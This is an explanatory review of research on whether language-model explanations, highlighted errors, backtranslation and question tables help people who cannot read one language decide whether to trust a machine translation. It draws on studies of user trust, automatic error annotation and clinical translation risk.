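# Language-model explanations of translation errors: their effect on users' decisions and trust

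## Judging a translation you cannot read

Machine translation (MT) software translates text without a human translator. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of MT users are not language professionals, and a count of more than a billion installations of the Google Translate app by 2021. Many of these users cannot read one of the two languages involved. Users can now ask large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for a short, plain-language explanation of what is right or wrong with a translation. Researchers have only begun to test whether such explanations help people decide when to use a translation, and what people do when an explanation is wrong.

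*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) builds an experiment around a typical case. An English speaker who follows official COVID-19 guidance wants to share it with a neighbour who reads only Spanish. Producing the Spanish takes a second, but it is harder to decide whether to send it as it is or find someone bilingual to check it first.

The English text here is the source and the Spanish text is the target. The sender reads only the English, and the neighbour reads only the Spanish. Both are monolingual users, meaning people who read only one of a translation's two languages and so cannot check it by comparing the texts.

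### Errors that read well

Translation researchers split quality into adequacy, which is how well the translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency, which is how naturally it reads. A translation can have one without the other. For example, the Virginia Department of Health used Google Translate for the Spanish version of its website during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. The American Translators Association reported that "the vaccine is not required" became "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary". Students at George Mason University noticed the error, and one of their teachers raised it with the state's vaccination advisory group.

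The Spanish sentence is good Spanish, and the department defended it. A spokeswoman quoted by the television station WAVY argued that many Spanish speakers understood it as intended, to mean that nobody would force the vaccine on them. Adequacy therefore depends partly on what readers will take a sentence to mean. Competent people can disagree about that, and someone who reads no Spanish cannot take part in the debate.

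Fluent errors of this kind are more dangerous than garbled ones because nothing prompts anyone to check. The neighbour will probably ask what the sender meant if he receives garbled Spanish, but he has no reason to ask about a smooth sentence with the wrong advice in it. The sender can't see either kind of error. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, mention a case from October 2017 in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

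Martindale and Carpuat found that 434 of the 43,911 segments submitted by competing systems to a 2016 translation contest, just under 1%, were misleading, meaning fluent but inadequate. They studied an older generation of software, but already noted that neural systems, then new, wrote more fluently than their predecessors and sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the input. LLM translations are almost always fluent, and Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* that fluency may therefore no longer distinguish good translations from poor ones.

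Translation software gives readers little help with this. Liebling, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, reviewed who uses machine translation, including in health care, law and policing, and found that popular interfaces give few if any signs of uncertainty. Providers list a pair of languages as supported or not, although quality varies widely between pairs and even between the two directions of one pair. Readers usually get a general disclaimer instead. The Virginia Department of Health, for example, states that it does not guarantee the accuracy of Google Translate's output. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to every sentence on the site, so it doesn't help a reader tell which ones to doubt.

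### What moves people's trust

Trust is an attitude that a person reports, for instance on a rating scale. Reliance is acting on the translation, such as by sending the text, following the directions or taking the dose. Someone can distrust a translation and still use it because there is nothing else to use. Over-reliance means following an output when it is wrong, and appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

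In a 2018 pilot study of trust, Martindale and Carpuat recruited American adults online and showed each one five machine-translated news passages in English. After each passage, participants rated their trust in that translation and in the system as a whole, then read a human translation of the same passage and rated again. Everyone saw good translations of the first three passages and the last. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a disfluent one, and 28 saw a misleading one that read reasonably well but had a different meaning from the original.

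Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent passage, then recovered as soon as a good translation followed. Among participants who read the misleading passage, trust fell by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in the control group, even though they had just read a human translation whose meaning contradicted the machine translation. Their rating of the misleading passage itself rose slightly afterwards, from 3.00 to 3.11, well within chance.

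Martindale and Carpuat had predicted the opposite, that people would resent being misled more than being confused. To explain the result, they suggested that either fluency matters more to people or people have trouble judging adequacy at all. The pilot cannot show which explanation is right. It had one example of each error, nothing was at stake, and nobody checked whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may never have realised that the machine had misled them. The disfluent passage was also fairly low in adequacy, and half of the participants who had understood every other passage got its comprehension question wrong, so some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to not being able to follow the text. The result still matters historically as an early sign that people lose trust over the errors they can see.

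### A lost item in a museum

Seven years later, Xiao and colleagues studied the same problem but also asked participants to make a decision. They ran the study at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and collected usable responses from 452 visitors. Of these, 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well.

Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. There were four rounds. In each one the visitor saw a Spanish message about a place and an English translation of it, judged whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and rated their confidence in the choice. The researchers then told them whether they had picked the right picture. The translations in the first and last rounds were correct. Those in the two middle rounds contained errors,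 and each visitor met only one sort:

- A fluency error that left the choice of picture unaffected, such as "I looked at the children's bros in the library room", where the Spanish had books.
- An adequacy error that changed the meaning but still pointed to the right picture.
- An adequacy error that pointed to the wrong picture.

The same Spanish sentence was used for both the harmless and the harmful adequacy error. "Había varias pantallas chicas" means "There were several small screens", but "chicas" can also mean girls, and the translation shown was "There were several girls in glasses". In the harmless version, the correct picture contained screens showing women in glasses. In the harmful version, the correct picture showed a set of framed screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a smiling girl in glasses.

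Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but missed both kinds of adequacy error. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice any kind, even the fluency errors that English speakers had spotted when the researchers validated the materials. This last result is surprising, because people without the source text reacted strongly to bad English in the 2018 pilot. It also rests on only 63 people across three conditions, so the study could have missed a modest ability to spot such errors.

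Harmful adequacy errors cut the odds of picking the right picture by a factor of about nine for visitors with little or no Spanish (a coefficient of −2.18 on the log-odds scale), but did not reduce them for visitors who knew the language well. Confidence rose somewhat with knowledge of Spanish but did not differ significantly by type of error. People who chose the wrong picture because of the translation did not suspect a mistake until the researchers told them.

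Xiao and colleagues think people who don't know the language follow a bad translation because they have no strategy for evaluating it and no alternative to it, not because they believe it is right. Visitors with less Spanish were less confident but followed the translation anyway. Visitors who encountered the harmful errors were more likely to report that they had tried comparing the Spanish with the English, which was sensible but did not work without knowing Spanish.

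This account seems plausible, though the study's design also contributed to the behaviour. Visitors had to choose one of two pictures, and could not answer "I can't tell" or ask somebody bilingual. Those who knew no Spanish had little to rely on except the English text, so following it counts as over-reliance when the result is wrong, but it was hardly a failure of judgment. The sender with the Spanish-speaking neighbour is better placed because she can hold the message back, but she has no reason to hold back one message rather than another.

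The museum study measured trust with one question at the end, about how willing visitors were to use the translator again. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after harmful ones and 2.81 after fluency errors. Both lower averages differed significantly from the highest, but the gaps were small. Still, unlike in 2018, misleading translations did reduce trust, probably because the researchers had told these visitors that their choice was wrong, which nobody does in ordinary use. The visitors were also volunteers in a language museum with nothing at stake, so they may have read more carefully than most people do.

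### Looking harder does not fix it

The problem does not seem to shrink much when people can see the source, or once they have used a system for a while.

Mao and colleagues gave 306 English-speaking participants an English source and an English output that they were told had been translated into Chinese and back, so they could read both texts. Some outputs stayed close to the source, and others were easier to read but had dropped more of its content. For simple stories, participants rated the closer version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius, they rated the two versions practically the same, with a difference of 0.02 points, although the easier version had lost far more content. The study used prepared paraphrases instead of real translations and only two texts at each level of difficulty, and the two kinds of output went to participants recruited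 at different times. Even so, the results suggest that people who can read the source cannot always use it to judge a translation.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people a series of French recordings with English translations and had them decide which sentences to send to a professional. Sending a sentence lost them points. People with intermediate or fluent French got better at this with experience. Those with only basic French struggled to improve and tended to send more sentences to be safe. Participants most readily picked up on surface cues: incomplete or unnatural wording, and speech that was noisy or easy to mishear.

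Some people invent their own tests. *Machine Translation in the Wild*, a 2026 study of the translation feature built into the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, describes users who fed it artificial codes and symbols and could check the output because they knew what the answer should be. Success on these tests is little evidence that the feature is accurate for a language they cannot read. The study suggests that users may accept the output by default in that case.

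### Two things to trust

An LLM explanation is meant to fill this gap. Other aids include highlighted errors, a translation back into English, and tables of questions and answers, but only the explanation gives a judgment in ordinary sentences. For the Virginia website, a sender who knows no Spanish could have acted on an explanation that "necesaria" can mean that people do not need the vaccine, whereas the English only means that they are free to refuse it.

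She would also have to trust the explanation without being able to check it, because it is about a text she cannot read and comes from a language model that makes mistakes too. She can now trust either the translation or the explanation too much, and those two mistakes can lead to opposite decisions.

| Translation | Explanation | If she follows the explanation | If she acts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
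| Good | Correct approval | Sends a good translation | Holds back a good translation |
| Good | False criticism | Holds back a good translation | Sends a good translation |
| Bad | Correct criticism | Holds back a bad translation | Sends a bad translation |
| Bad | False reassurance | Sends a bad translation | Holds back a bad translation |

A sender who believes a false reassurance trusts both the explanation and the translation too much. A sender who believes a false criticism also trusts the explanation too much, but she rejects a good translation. Anyone who looked only at how she treated the translation would call her cautious, but if she knows nobody bilingual, the neighbour gets no advice.

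Users may follow a warning too readily. In the study by Han and colleagues, one group of 15 saw suspected errors highlighted. They answered 70.0% of questions correctly, against 64.6% in the group without help, but their average score was lower, 38.5 points against 46.9, because they often spent points on a new translation of whatever was highlighted. Some of those words may well have been wrong without mattering to the question, so the result does not quite show that users believe false criticism. It is still worrying, because an LLM explanation also gives an argument for its criticism, which could make it more persuasive than a highlight.

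The table leaves out a mixed case, in which the translation is bad but the explanation criticises it for something other than the real error. The sender rightly holds the message back, but now believes something false about the Spanish. If she then asks for a new translation that changes only what the explanation criticised, the real error may remain.

There are two questions to ask about these explanations: do they help people send more of the good translations and fewer of the bad ones, and do people believe them when they are wrong? Explanations can improve decisions overall even if people believe the wrong ones. If a model's explanations were right nine times out of ten, a sender who believed every one would decide far better than she could alone, but she would have no way to catch the wrong ones.

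## How a language model explains a translation error

A user can paste a source text and its translation into a chatbot and ask what is wrong, but researchers usually break the job into steps. First, a person or a program marks the words that contain an error, called an error span. The language model then names the type of error and its severity, gives a reason in ordinary sentences, and may add a corrected translation. In some set-ups, the language model also marks the error span.

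*xTower* (Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which "All were wearing avalanche beacons" was translated into German as "Alle trugen Lawinenschilder". The model receives the translation with the last word already marked as a major error. It explains that the word means "avalanche signs", whereas beacons are devices for finding people under the snow, and offers the correction "Alle trugen Lawinensuchgeräte". An English speaker who knows no German can follow the explanation but can check only the description of beacons.

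The error types and severities usually come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional annotators mark each error in a translation. A translation has an accuracy error when it adds or omits something, gets the meaning wrong, or leaves words in the source language. Fluency errors include mistakes in grammar, spelling, punctuation and level of formality. Other types cover terminology, awkward style and local conventions, such as date formats.

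Annotators' marks can also be turned into a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard formula, which deducts five points for a major error, one for a minor error and a tenth of a point for a punctuation error. A message with one reversed instruction therefore scores the same as one with five awkward phrases. That may be acceptable for comparing translation systems, but the sender needs to know which kind of error her message contains.

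Definitions of severity vary, and the differences matter for errors that read well. In the prompt that Almaghout and colleagues used, a major error is one that may confuse or mislead the reader because the meaning has changed significantly. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) defines critical errors as those that inhibit comprehension, major errors as those that disrupt the flow, and minor errors as those that do neither. Virginia's "la vacuna no es necesaria" is easy to understand and flows well, so it would be a minor error on a literal reading of the *GEMBA-MQM* definitions, though a language model may not apply them so literally.

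### Asking a general-purpose model

Simply asking a language model to assess a translation requires no special training and works for any languages the model handles. Ki and colleagues also prompted a language model for the explanations in their experiment. But the model can answer an open request in any form, from a verdict with no reason to a list of trivial improvements. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *INSTRUCTSCORE* that such free-form reasons do not necessarily agree with human judgments.

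Kocmi and Federmann had earlier asked GPT models for a single quality score per segment (a sentence or short passage). For GEMBA-MQM, they based the prompt on the guidelines for human annotators. The prompt gives GPT-4 the role of annotator, supplies the source and the translation, lists the MQM error types and subtypes, and defines the severity levels. It also includes three worked examples of the expected answer, which are the same for every language pair.

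The output lists errors by type and severity without giving reasons, but other researchers have added explanations. The version of the prompt in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) requires one for each error. In one of its worked examples, the explanation is that a German translation has dropped the phrase "the account holder". Wang, Arnoult and Kamran also asked for an explanation of every error in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026).

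A structured prompt can itself cause false alarms. An earlier version of GEMBA-MQM included local conventions in its list of error types, and GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned 32% of all the errors it reported in fifteen languages to that type. In one case, a Czech sentence and its English translation both gave an entrance fee of 16.50 euros, but the model marked "euros" as a currency error. Kocmi and Federmann suspect that this happened because the Czech Republic does not use the euro. When they removed local conventions from the list, about half of the errors previously assigned to that type appeared under other types and the rest disappeared. The translations had not changed, so the errors the model reported depended partly on the error types listed in the prompt.

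GEMBA-MQM was built to rank translation systems. In preliminary results from the 2023 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), it put 96.5% of pairs of systems in the same order as human annotators did. This is weak evidence that it can judge the sender's single message accurately, because mistakes about individual sentences partly cancel out over a large test set.

### Training a model to explain

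Xu and colleagues trained a small open model, InstructScore, on synthetic translation errors. They gave GPT-4 a correct sentence and specified the number, types and severity of the errors to introduce. GPT-4 wrote the faulty version, explained each error, and rephrased the correct sentence to serve as a reference translation. InstructScore learned from these examples to compare a translation with a reference, report the location, type and severity of each error, and explain it.

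InstructScore compares a translation with a correct reference translation, not with the source text. A sender could not use it, because anyone who had a correct Spanish version would send that instead. Its failures, which Xu and colleagues catalogued, are still informative. Some reports described errors that did not exist, and others explained real errors wrongly. One report listed as an error the addition of the words "whole family loves reading", which appeared only in the reference.

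To reduce such failures, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 check the reports through a series of simple questions. Each reported error has four fields, and a report's score is the share of its fields that are correct. A report of four errors scores 11/16 if one error is entirely spurious and one field of another is wrong. The researchers generated several reports for each translation, kept the best-scoring one and trained the model again on those, which raised human ratings by 13.7%. However, GPT-4 supplied both the original explanations and the scores, so any mistake it made consistently could have survived both stages.

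Treviso and colleagues built xTower, a model that works without a reference translation. They had GPT-4 explain 63,188 errors that human annotators had marked, then trained xTower on those explanations. xTower receives the source, the translation with each error span marked as minor or major, and a one-word quality rating from "weak" to "best". It explains every marked span and then writes a corrected translation. In a fully automatic system, the marks come from xCOMET, which detects error spans but does not explain them.

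xTower's explanations depend on xCOMET's accuracy, because xTower is instructed to explain whatever xCOMET marks. Many of those marks were probably false alarms, since xCOMET marked 108,507 spans on the same test data and human annotators marked 69,564. xTower also does not explain errors that xCOMET misses.

Six native speakers of German or Chinese, all fluent in English, used a slider from 0 to 6 to rate how well 561 of the explanations fitted the marked errors. When humans had marked the errors, the average rating was 4.4 for English to German and 4.3 for Chinese to English. When xCOMET had marked them, the averages were 3.5 and 3.4. Good grammar also counted toward the rating, so fluent writing may have raised the scores somewhat.

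Treviso and colleagues then estimated how often the marks and the explanations were right, counting an explanation as good if its average rating was at least 4:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words contain an error | 31.3% | 14.1% |
| Marked words are fine | 27.8% | 26.8% |

The 27.8% is to xTower's credit, because a good explanation of a false alarm makes clear that the marked words are correct. One explanation correctly described a marked German phrase about being tormented by guilt as idiomatic. But about 41% of the explanations were poor. One described a hyphen in a headline about the fashion house Balenciaga as not incorrect but possibly awkward. A sender would learn nothing from that and might still hesitate to send a good translation.

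Four of the raters also judged how helpful 182 explanations were, on what Treviso and colleagues call a six-point scale. The average scores for helping raters understand the error were 4.6 for English to German and 4.4 for Chinese to English. The scores for guiding them towards a better translation were lower, at 3.9 and 3.3. One rater remarked that many explanations made the error very clear but didn't suggest how to fix it. These are best-case figures, because Treviso and colleagues included only errors that humans had marked and explanations that had scored at least 4 for fit.

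The raters could also read both languages. Someone who knows German can see that "Lawinenschilder" is wrong and judge how well the explanation describes the problem, while a monolingual user relies on the explanation to learn that there is a problem. The study collected opinions and didn't require anyone to decide whether to use a translation, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would help the sender.

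Corrections have the same limitation. On average, xTower's corrections improved translations on an automatic quality metric, but the gains came mostly from poor translations, and it was often better to leave a good one alone. On the same metric, GPT-3.5 did better in all three language pairs when it translated the source from scratch. The sender cannot tell whether a correction improves her message, so accepting one means trusting a new translation as well as the explanation.

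### How accurate the annotations are now

xTower dates from 2024, and researchers now often have language models mark the errors themselves. Three studies from 2026 compared the models' marks with those of human annotators. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's reported errors that the human also marked) with recall (the share of the human's errors that the model reported). If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are.

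Almaghout and colleagues at Apple tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) studied English-to-Russian translations, each annotated by three professional linguists. Both teams counted two marks as a match if they overlapped by even one character.

| Study and material | Humans with each other | Models with humans |
|---|---|---|
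| Almaghout and colleagues, WMT 2023, two language pairs | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Same study, web texts, 70 language pairs | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Same study, WMT 2025, 14 language pairs | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Popov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Same study, GPT-5.4 with a new prompt | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Same study, three models combined | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Human annotators often disagree. Two professional linguists would probably give a sender two different lists of errors, so a model that departs from one annotator's list is not necessarily wrong. A model's performance also depends heavily on the prompt. Popov and colleagues used a short task description and two carefully chosen examples to raise GPT-5.4 from well below the linguists' level to slightly above it.

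Missed errors matter more to the sender than the overall score. With the GEMBA-MQM prompt, GPT-5.4 found only 45% of the serious errors that a linguist had marked. The new prompt raised this to 75%, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combined found 82%. A second linguist found 65%, so the best set-ups compare well with a professional, but they still miss roughly a fifth to a quarter of the serious errors the first linguist marked.

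The models in Almaghout and colleagues' study had particular trouble with minor errors, scoring between 0.12 and 0.17 on the WMT 2023 texts, against 0.33 for humans. They were also poor at omissions, scoring between 0.06 and 0.30, against 0.36 for humans. In another test, about 60% of translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators and models were both instructed to give those translations zero. The annotators did, but the models gave them high scores.

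Language models can also be too critical. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o reported 3.29 errors per segment in translations from Chinese to English, while human annotators marked 1.59. The models also rated errors as more severe. Humans marked roughly one major error for every four minor ones, whereas GPT-4 Turbo reported more major errors than minor ones.

Most of the additional errors had some basis in the text, though. GPT-4o, for example, marked "The battery is working" as a major error because the Chinese says that the battery is in use. The objection to the wording is fair, but it would be a poor reason to hold back most messages. When Wang and colleagues asked for severity ratings from 1 to 5 and discarded errors rated 1 or 2, the number of errors fell by almost half.

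Their models are now old, and not all newer models mark too many errors. In the study by Popov and colleagues, linguists marked an average of 5.28 errors per translation, leaving out trivial ones. GPT-5.4 marked 5.57 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked 5.09, but DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 11.96. Whether a sender gets too many warnings depends a good deal on which model she uses.

The reports can influence even people who can check them. In a preliminary study, Popov and colleagues showed reports from the three combined models to linguists who had already annotated the translations. The linguists then raised their count from 5.60 errors per translation to 7.04 and lowered their average accuracy rating from 76.6 to 72.3. They did not adopt everything in the reports, and the study did not test whether their revised annotations were more correct.

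### Four explanations of one bad translation

F1 shows whether a model marked the right words, but the sender also depends on the reason it gives. Suppose, in an invented example, that she wants to send her neighbour this advice:

- English: "Do not go to the clinic unless you have trouble breathing."
- Spanish: "No vaya a la clínica si tiene dificultad para respirar."

The Spanish is fluent, but it means "Do not go to the clinic if you have trouble breathing." The table shows four explanations (also invented) that a language model might give, and what a sender would do if they believed each one.

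| Kind of explanation | What it tells her | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Si" means "if", so the Spanish tells people with trouble breathing to stay away. It should say "a menos que tenga". | Holds the message back, or corrects it and sends good advice |
| Misses the error | The translation is accurate and natural. The polite form "vaya" suits health advice. | Sends dangerous advice |
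| Reports an error that is not there | "Dificultad para respirar" means a blocked nose. It should say "falta de aire". | Holds the message back, or changes those words and sends dangerous advice |
| Finds the error but gives a wrong reason | "Si tiene" is too informal for health advice. "En caso de que tenga" would be better. | Sends dangerous advice, with or without the change |

The explanation that misses the error includes a true remark, that "vaya" is the polite form. If the user looked this up and found it was right, she might trust the rest of the explanation more.

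The criticism of "dificultad para respirar" is false, because the phrase does mean trouble breathing. If the criticism leads her to hold the message back, she avoids the harm by luck, since she has trusted the explanation too much, but not the translation. If she makes the suggested change instead, she may feel safer, although the Spanish still tells people who are short of breath to stay away from the clinic.

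The complaint about formality may be the most misleading of the four. It marks exactly the right words but presents a dangerous error as a matter of tone, so she has little reason to hold the message back. The suggested replacement, "en caso de que", also means "if", so it doesn't fix the error. A measure of overlapping spans would still score this explanation the same as the correct one, since both mark "si".

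A measure that also required the right type of error would detect the difference here, because this is a mistranslation, not a formality error. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's F1 for error types was 0.26, and at most 0.37 after they improved the prompt. An explanation could still pass such a measure if it correctly labeled "si" a mistranslation but gave the wrong meaning for it.

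## Highlights, backtranslation and question tables

LLM explanations are one of several aids for people who cannot read a translation. Software can also highlight suspect words, translate the message back into the sender's language, or ask questions about the message and compare the answers. Highlights and LLM explanations are explicit feedback because they include a judgement of the translation. Backtranslation and question-answer tables are implicit feedback because users compare the material and judge the translation themselves. Ki and colleagues compared all four in a study of users who do not know Spanish. Earlier studies of highlights and backtranslation also show a good deal about how people use them.

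The invented clinic message is a convenient test for each aid. The English tells the neighbour not to go to the clinic unless he has trouble breathing, but the Spanish tells him not to go if he has trouble breathing.

### Highlighted words

Several recent studies take their highlights from xCOMET, the program that marked errors for xTower. In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) describe training it on quality scores and error marks from human annotators. It can read a translation alongside the source text, a reference translation or both. The sender has no reference, so xCOMET would have to judge her translation against the source alone. Judging a translation automatically without a human reference is called quality estimation (QE).

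xCOMET labels each word or part of a word in the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error, then joins neighbouring errors into spans. It also gives the whole translation a score between 0 and 1. One component of that score starts from 25 points, deducts the usual MQM points for minor and major errors and ten for each critical error, and divides the result by 25. A translation with one critical and two minor errors would get 13/25, or 0.52, on this component.

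For the clinic message, xCOMET would ideally highlight "si" in the colour for a critical error. The sender would then know where the serious error is, but not what it is. If xCOMET wrongly highlighted "vaya" instead, the highlight would look just as convincing to her. She could look up "si" in a dictionary and find that it means "if", but many errors cannot be traced to a single word. Omissions are especially hard to mark because the missing words are not there to highlight.

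Guerreiro and colleagues tested the highlights on news translations in three language pairs. Using only the source, the larger version of xCOMET had an average F1 of 0.255, against 0.262 for GPT-4 in October 2023. The researchers calculated F1 by counting matching characters, so these figures are not comparable with those from the 2026 studies that accepted any overlap.

In another test, they introduced serious errors into English translations of Chinese texts. The larger version of xCOMET reported no error in 0.2% of the translations with a changed negation, 10.7% of those with added text, and 17% of those in which a program had replaced words. The clinic error resembles a changed negation, so the first figure is encouraging. However, the tool that introduced the errors worked fully only in English, so the test is weak evidence about translations into Spanish.

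### Backtranslation

Anyone can backtranslate a message by pasting the translation into the same app and swapping the languages. An accurate backtranslation of the clinic message would be "Do not go to the clinic if you have difficulty breathing." The sender can compare this with her own sentence and see that the translation reversed her advice.

The backtranslation she reads is the result of two translations, and either could be wrong. Suppose she writes "several small screens" and gets the correct Spanish "varias pantallas chicas". If the software then translates "chicas" back as "girls", as in the museum study, she will reject a good translation because of an error that exists only in the backtranslation.

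A backtranslation can also hide a real error. "La vacuna no es necesaria" could easily come back as "The vaccine is not required", because "required" is one possible translation of "necesaria". The Virginia health department would then have seen its original wording and had no reason to doubt the Spanish.

### Questions and answers

Long messages are tedious to compare line by line, and a reader can overlook a small difference. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, therefore turn the comparison into a set of questions. Their method has four steps:

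1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the source, and another program discards any that contradict it.
2. A language model writes questions based on the source and the remaining facts, usually three or four per passage. Llama 3 70B worked best.
3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation.
4. The user sees the answers side by side, or a program compares them and calculates a score.

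The table shows how this might work for the clinic message. The questions and answers are invented, but the last column uses one of the measures that Ki and colleagues tested. This measure, a word-overlap F1, is twice the number of words the two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both.

| Question | Answer from the English | Answer from the backtranslation | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
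| When should you go to the clinic? | If you have trouble breathing | If you do not have difficulty breathing | 0.67 |
| Which place does the message mention? | The clinic | The clinic | 1.00 |
| Which symptom does it mention? | Trouble breathing | Difficulty breathing | 0.50 |

If there are N questions and D measures the similarity of two answers, the score for the translation is

AskQE = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from source, answer from backtranslation).

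Here the average is (0.67 + 1.00 + 0.50)/3, or 0.72. The harmless change from "trouble" to "difficulty" lowers the score more than the reversed advice does, because the two answers about when to go share most of their words. Measures that compare meaning may do better, and Ki and colleagues tried one. But the sender does not need a score, since she can see from the first row that the advice has changed.

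She would miss it if the model asked only the other two questions. The place matches and the symptoms mean the same thing, so she would probably send the message. A question-answer table can therefore falsely reassure users even when every answer is correct.

Mistakes in the backtranslation also carry over into the table. Ki and colleagues argue that a good translation system is unlikely to hide an error when translating back and will at worst add new ones, which would make the method too cautious. That seems optimistic for words like "necesaria". But they found that having the model answer English questions from a backtranslation worked better than having it answer them directly from the foreign text, especially for telling minor errors from critical ones.

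The scores only weakly separate good translations from bad ones. When GPT-4o introduced errors into COVID-19 texts, the average word F1 was 0.815 for spelling mistakes and 0.496 for changes of meaning. The gap was much smaller for naturally occurring errors in biomedical translations, where translations with only neutral marks scored 0.736 and those with a critical error scored 0.688.

Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject these biomedical translations, using a program instead of users. The program made each decision from the score. Rejecting a translation was correct if professionals had marked a major or critical error in it, and accepting it was correct otherwise. Decisions based on the question method were correct 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a direct comparison of the source with the backtranslation and 63.77% for xCOMET's score.

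That result looks less impressive beside a simpler rule in the same simulation, which rejected a translation when the number of mismatched answers passed a threshold. With the threshold at five, the rule was right 74.19% of the time, but passages had only 3.4 questions on average, so it must have accepted nearly every translation. With the threshold at one, its accuracy was 42.16%. Most mismatches were evidently harmless, so a sender who held back every message with one or two of them would reject many good translations.

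### What people did with the feedback

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian. Each form came with a request in English, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants could reword the English as often as they liked before submitting the translation, and then rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations on the same scale.

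For each form, the software randomly showed or hid three aids: a backtranslation, suggested paraphrases, and highlights. The highlights marked the English words that seemed to have caused translation errors, so users could read the marked words.

Backtranslation raised confidence by 0.6 points but made no significant difference to quality. Average confidence was 4.15 for people who saw only a backtranslation and 2.84 for people who saw only highlights. Their translations scored 4.24 and 4.13, respectively, for overall quality. The correlation between a person's confidence and the quality of the translation was 0.14.

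Most of the translations were good, with an average quality of 4.19 out of 5, so the people who saw backtranslations had reason to be confident, and those who saw highlights were probably too worried. The highlights were also unreliable, because the program that produced them had an F1 of only 0.14 for finding words with errors on the best Czech system. The averages do not show whether backtranslation also raised confidence in the few bad translations, which would be over-trust.

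The rewording helps explain why quality barely changed. Zouhar and colleagues compared the final version with an earlier complete draft in the minority of cases that had one. When people saw only a backtranslation, their final translation matched their own English better than the draft had, by 0.33 points, but their English matched the original request less well, by 0.24 points. Rewording did solve a real problem for one participant, whose sentence "I teach my son English" was translated with the Czech word for an Englishman until they changed "English" to "English language".

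The participants were trying to produce a good translation, but the sender has to decide whether to use one. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give translations to a patient who reads only Chinese. The researchers had used Google Translate on 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions. Three bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate, and nine of the 28 carried at least a moderate clinical risk.

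All the physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 of them judged the sentences again with a backtranslation, and the other 30 did so with a label from COMET-QE, a quality estimation program. Each label marked the translation as consistent with the source, as keeping most of its meaning, or as keeping only some of it.

The main measure combined accuracy with confidence. Mehandru and colleagues scored each correct decision as the physician's confidence rating divided by five, scored each wrong one as the negative of that amount, and averaged the scores over all the sentences. The published averages appear to be multiplied by 100, so someone who was always right and fully confident would score 100. Physicians shown the labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6. Those shown backtranslations went from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not a significant change.

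Backtranslation did much better on the most dangerous errors. The table shows how many physicians made the right decision on four of the sentences.

| Discharge instruction | Clinical risk | With backtranslation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and which medicines to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
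| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |

The labels explain much of this. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, COMET-QE labelled two as consistent with the source, five as keeping most of the meaning, and only two with the lowest label. Many physicians who saw a favourable label accepted a harmful translation, so they trusted both the feedback and the translation too much. Yet physicians in the label group rated their confidence in the quality labels at 2.6 out of 5, while those in the other group rated their confidence in Google Translate at 1.6.

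The labels did better overall because they helped physicians accept good translations, while backtranslation helped them refuse bad ones. Backtranslation may have made them more suspicious in general, since awkward English can come from either the original translation or the translation back. The balance would probably shift in ordinary use, because Mehandru and colleagues chose sentences that were likely to cause errors. They cite an earlier study in which about 8% of sentences translated into Chinese, and 2% into Spanish, risked significant harm. When most translations are good, general suspicion leads physicians to hold back many useful messages, although that may be worthwhile if it prevents a life-threatening mistake.

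These results are compatible with those from the web forms. A backtranslation reassures people if it closely matches the source and discourages them if it doesn't. Most of the Czech and Estonian translations were good, but nearly half of the Chinese ones were not.

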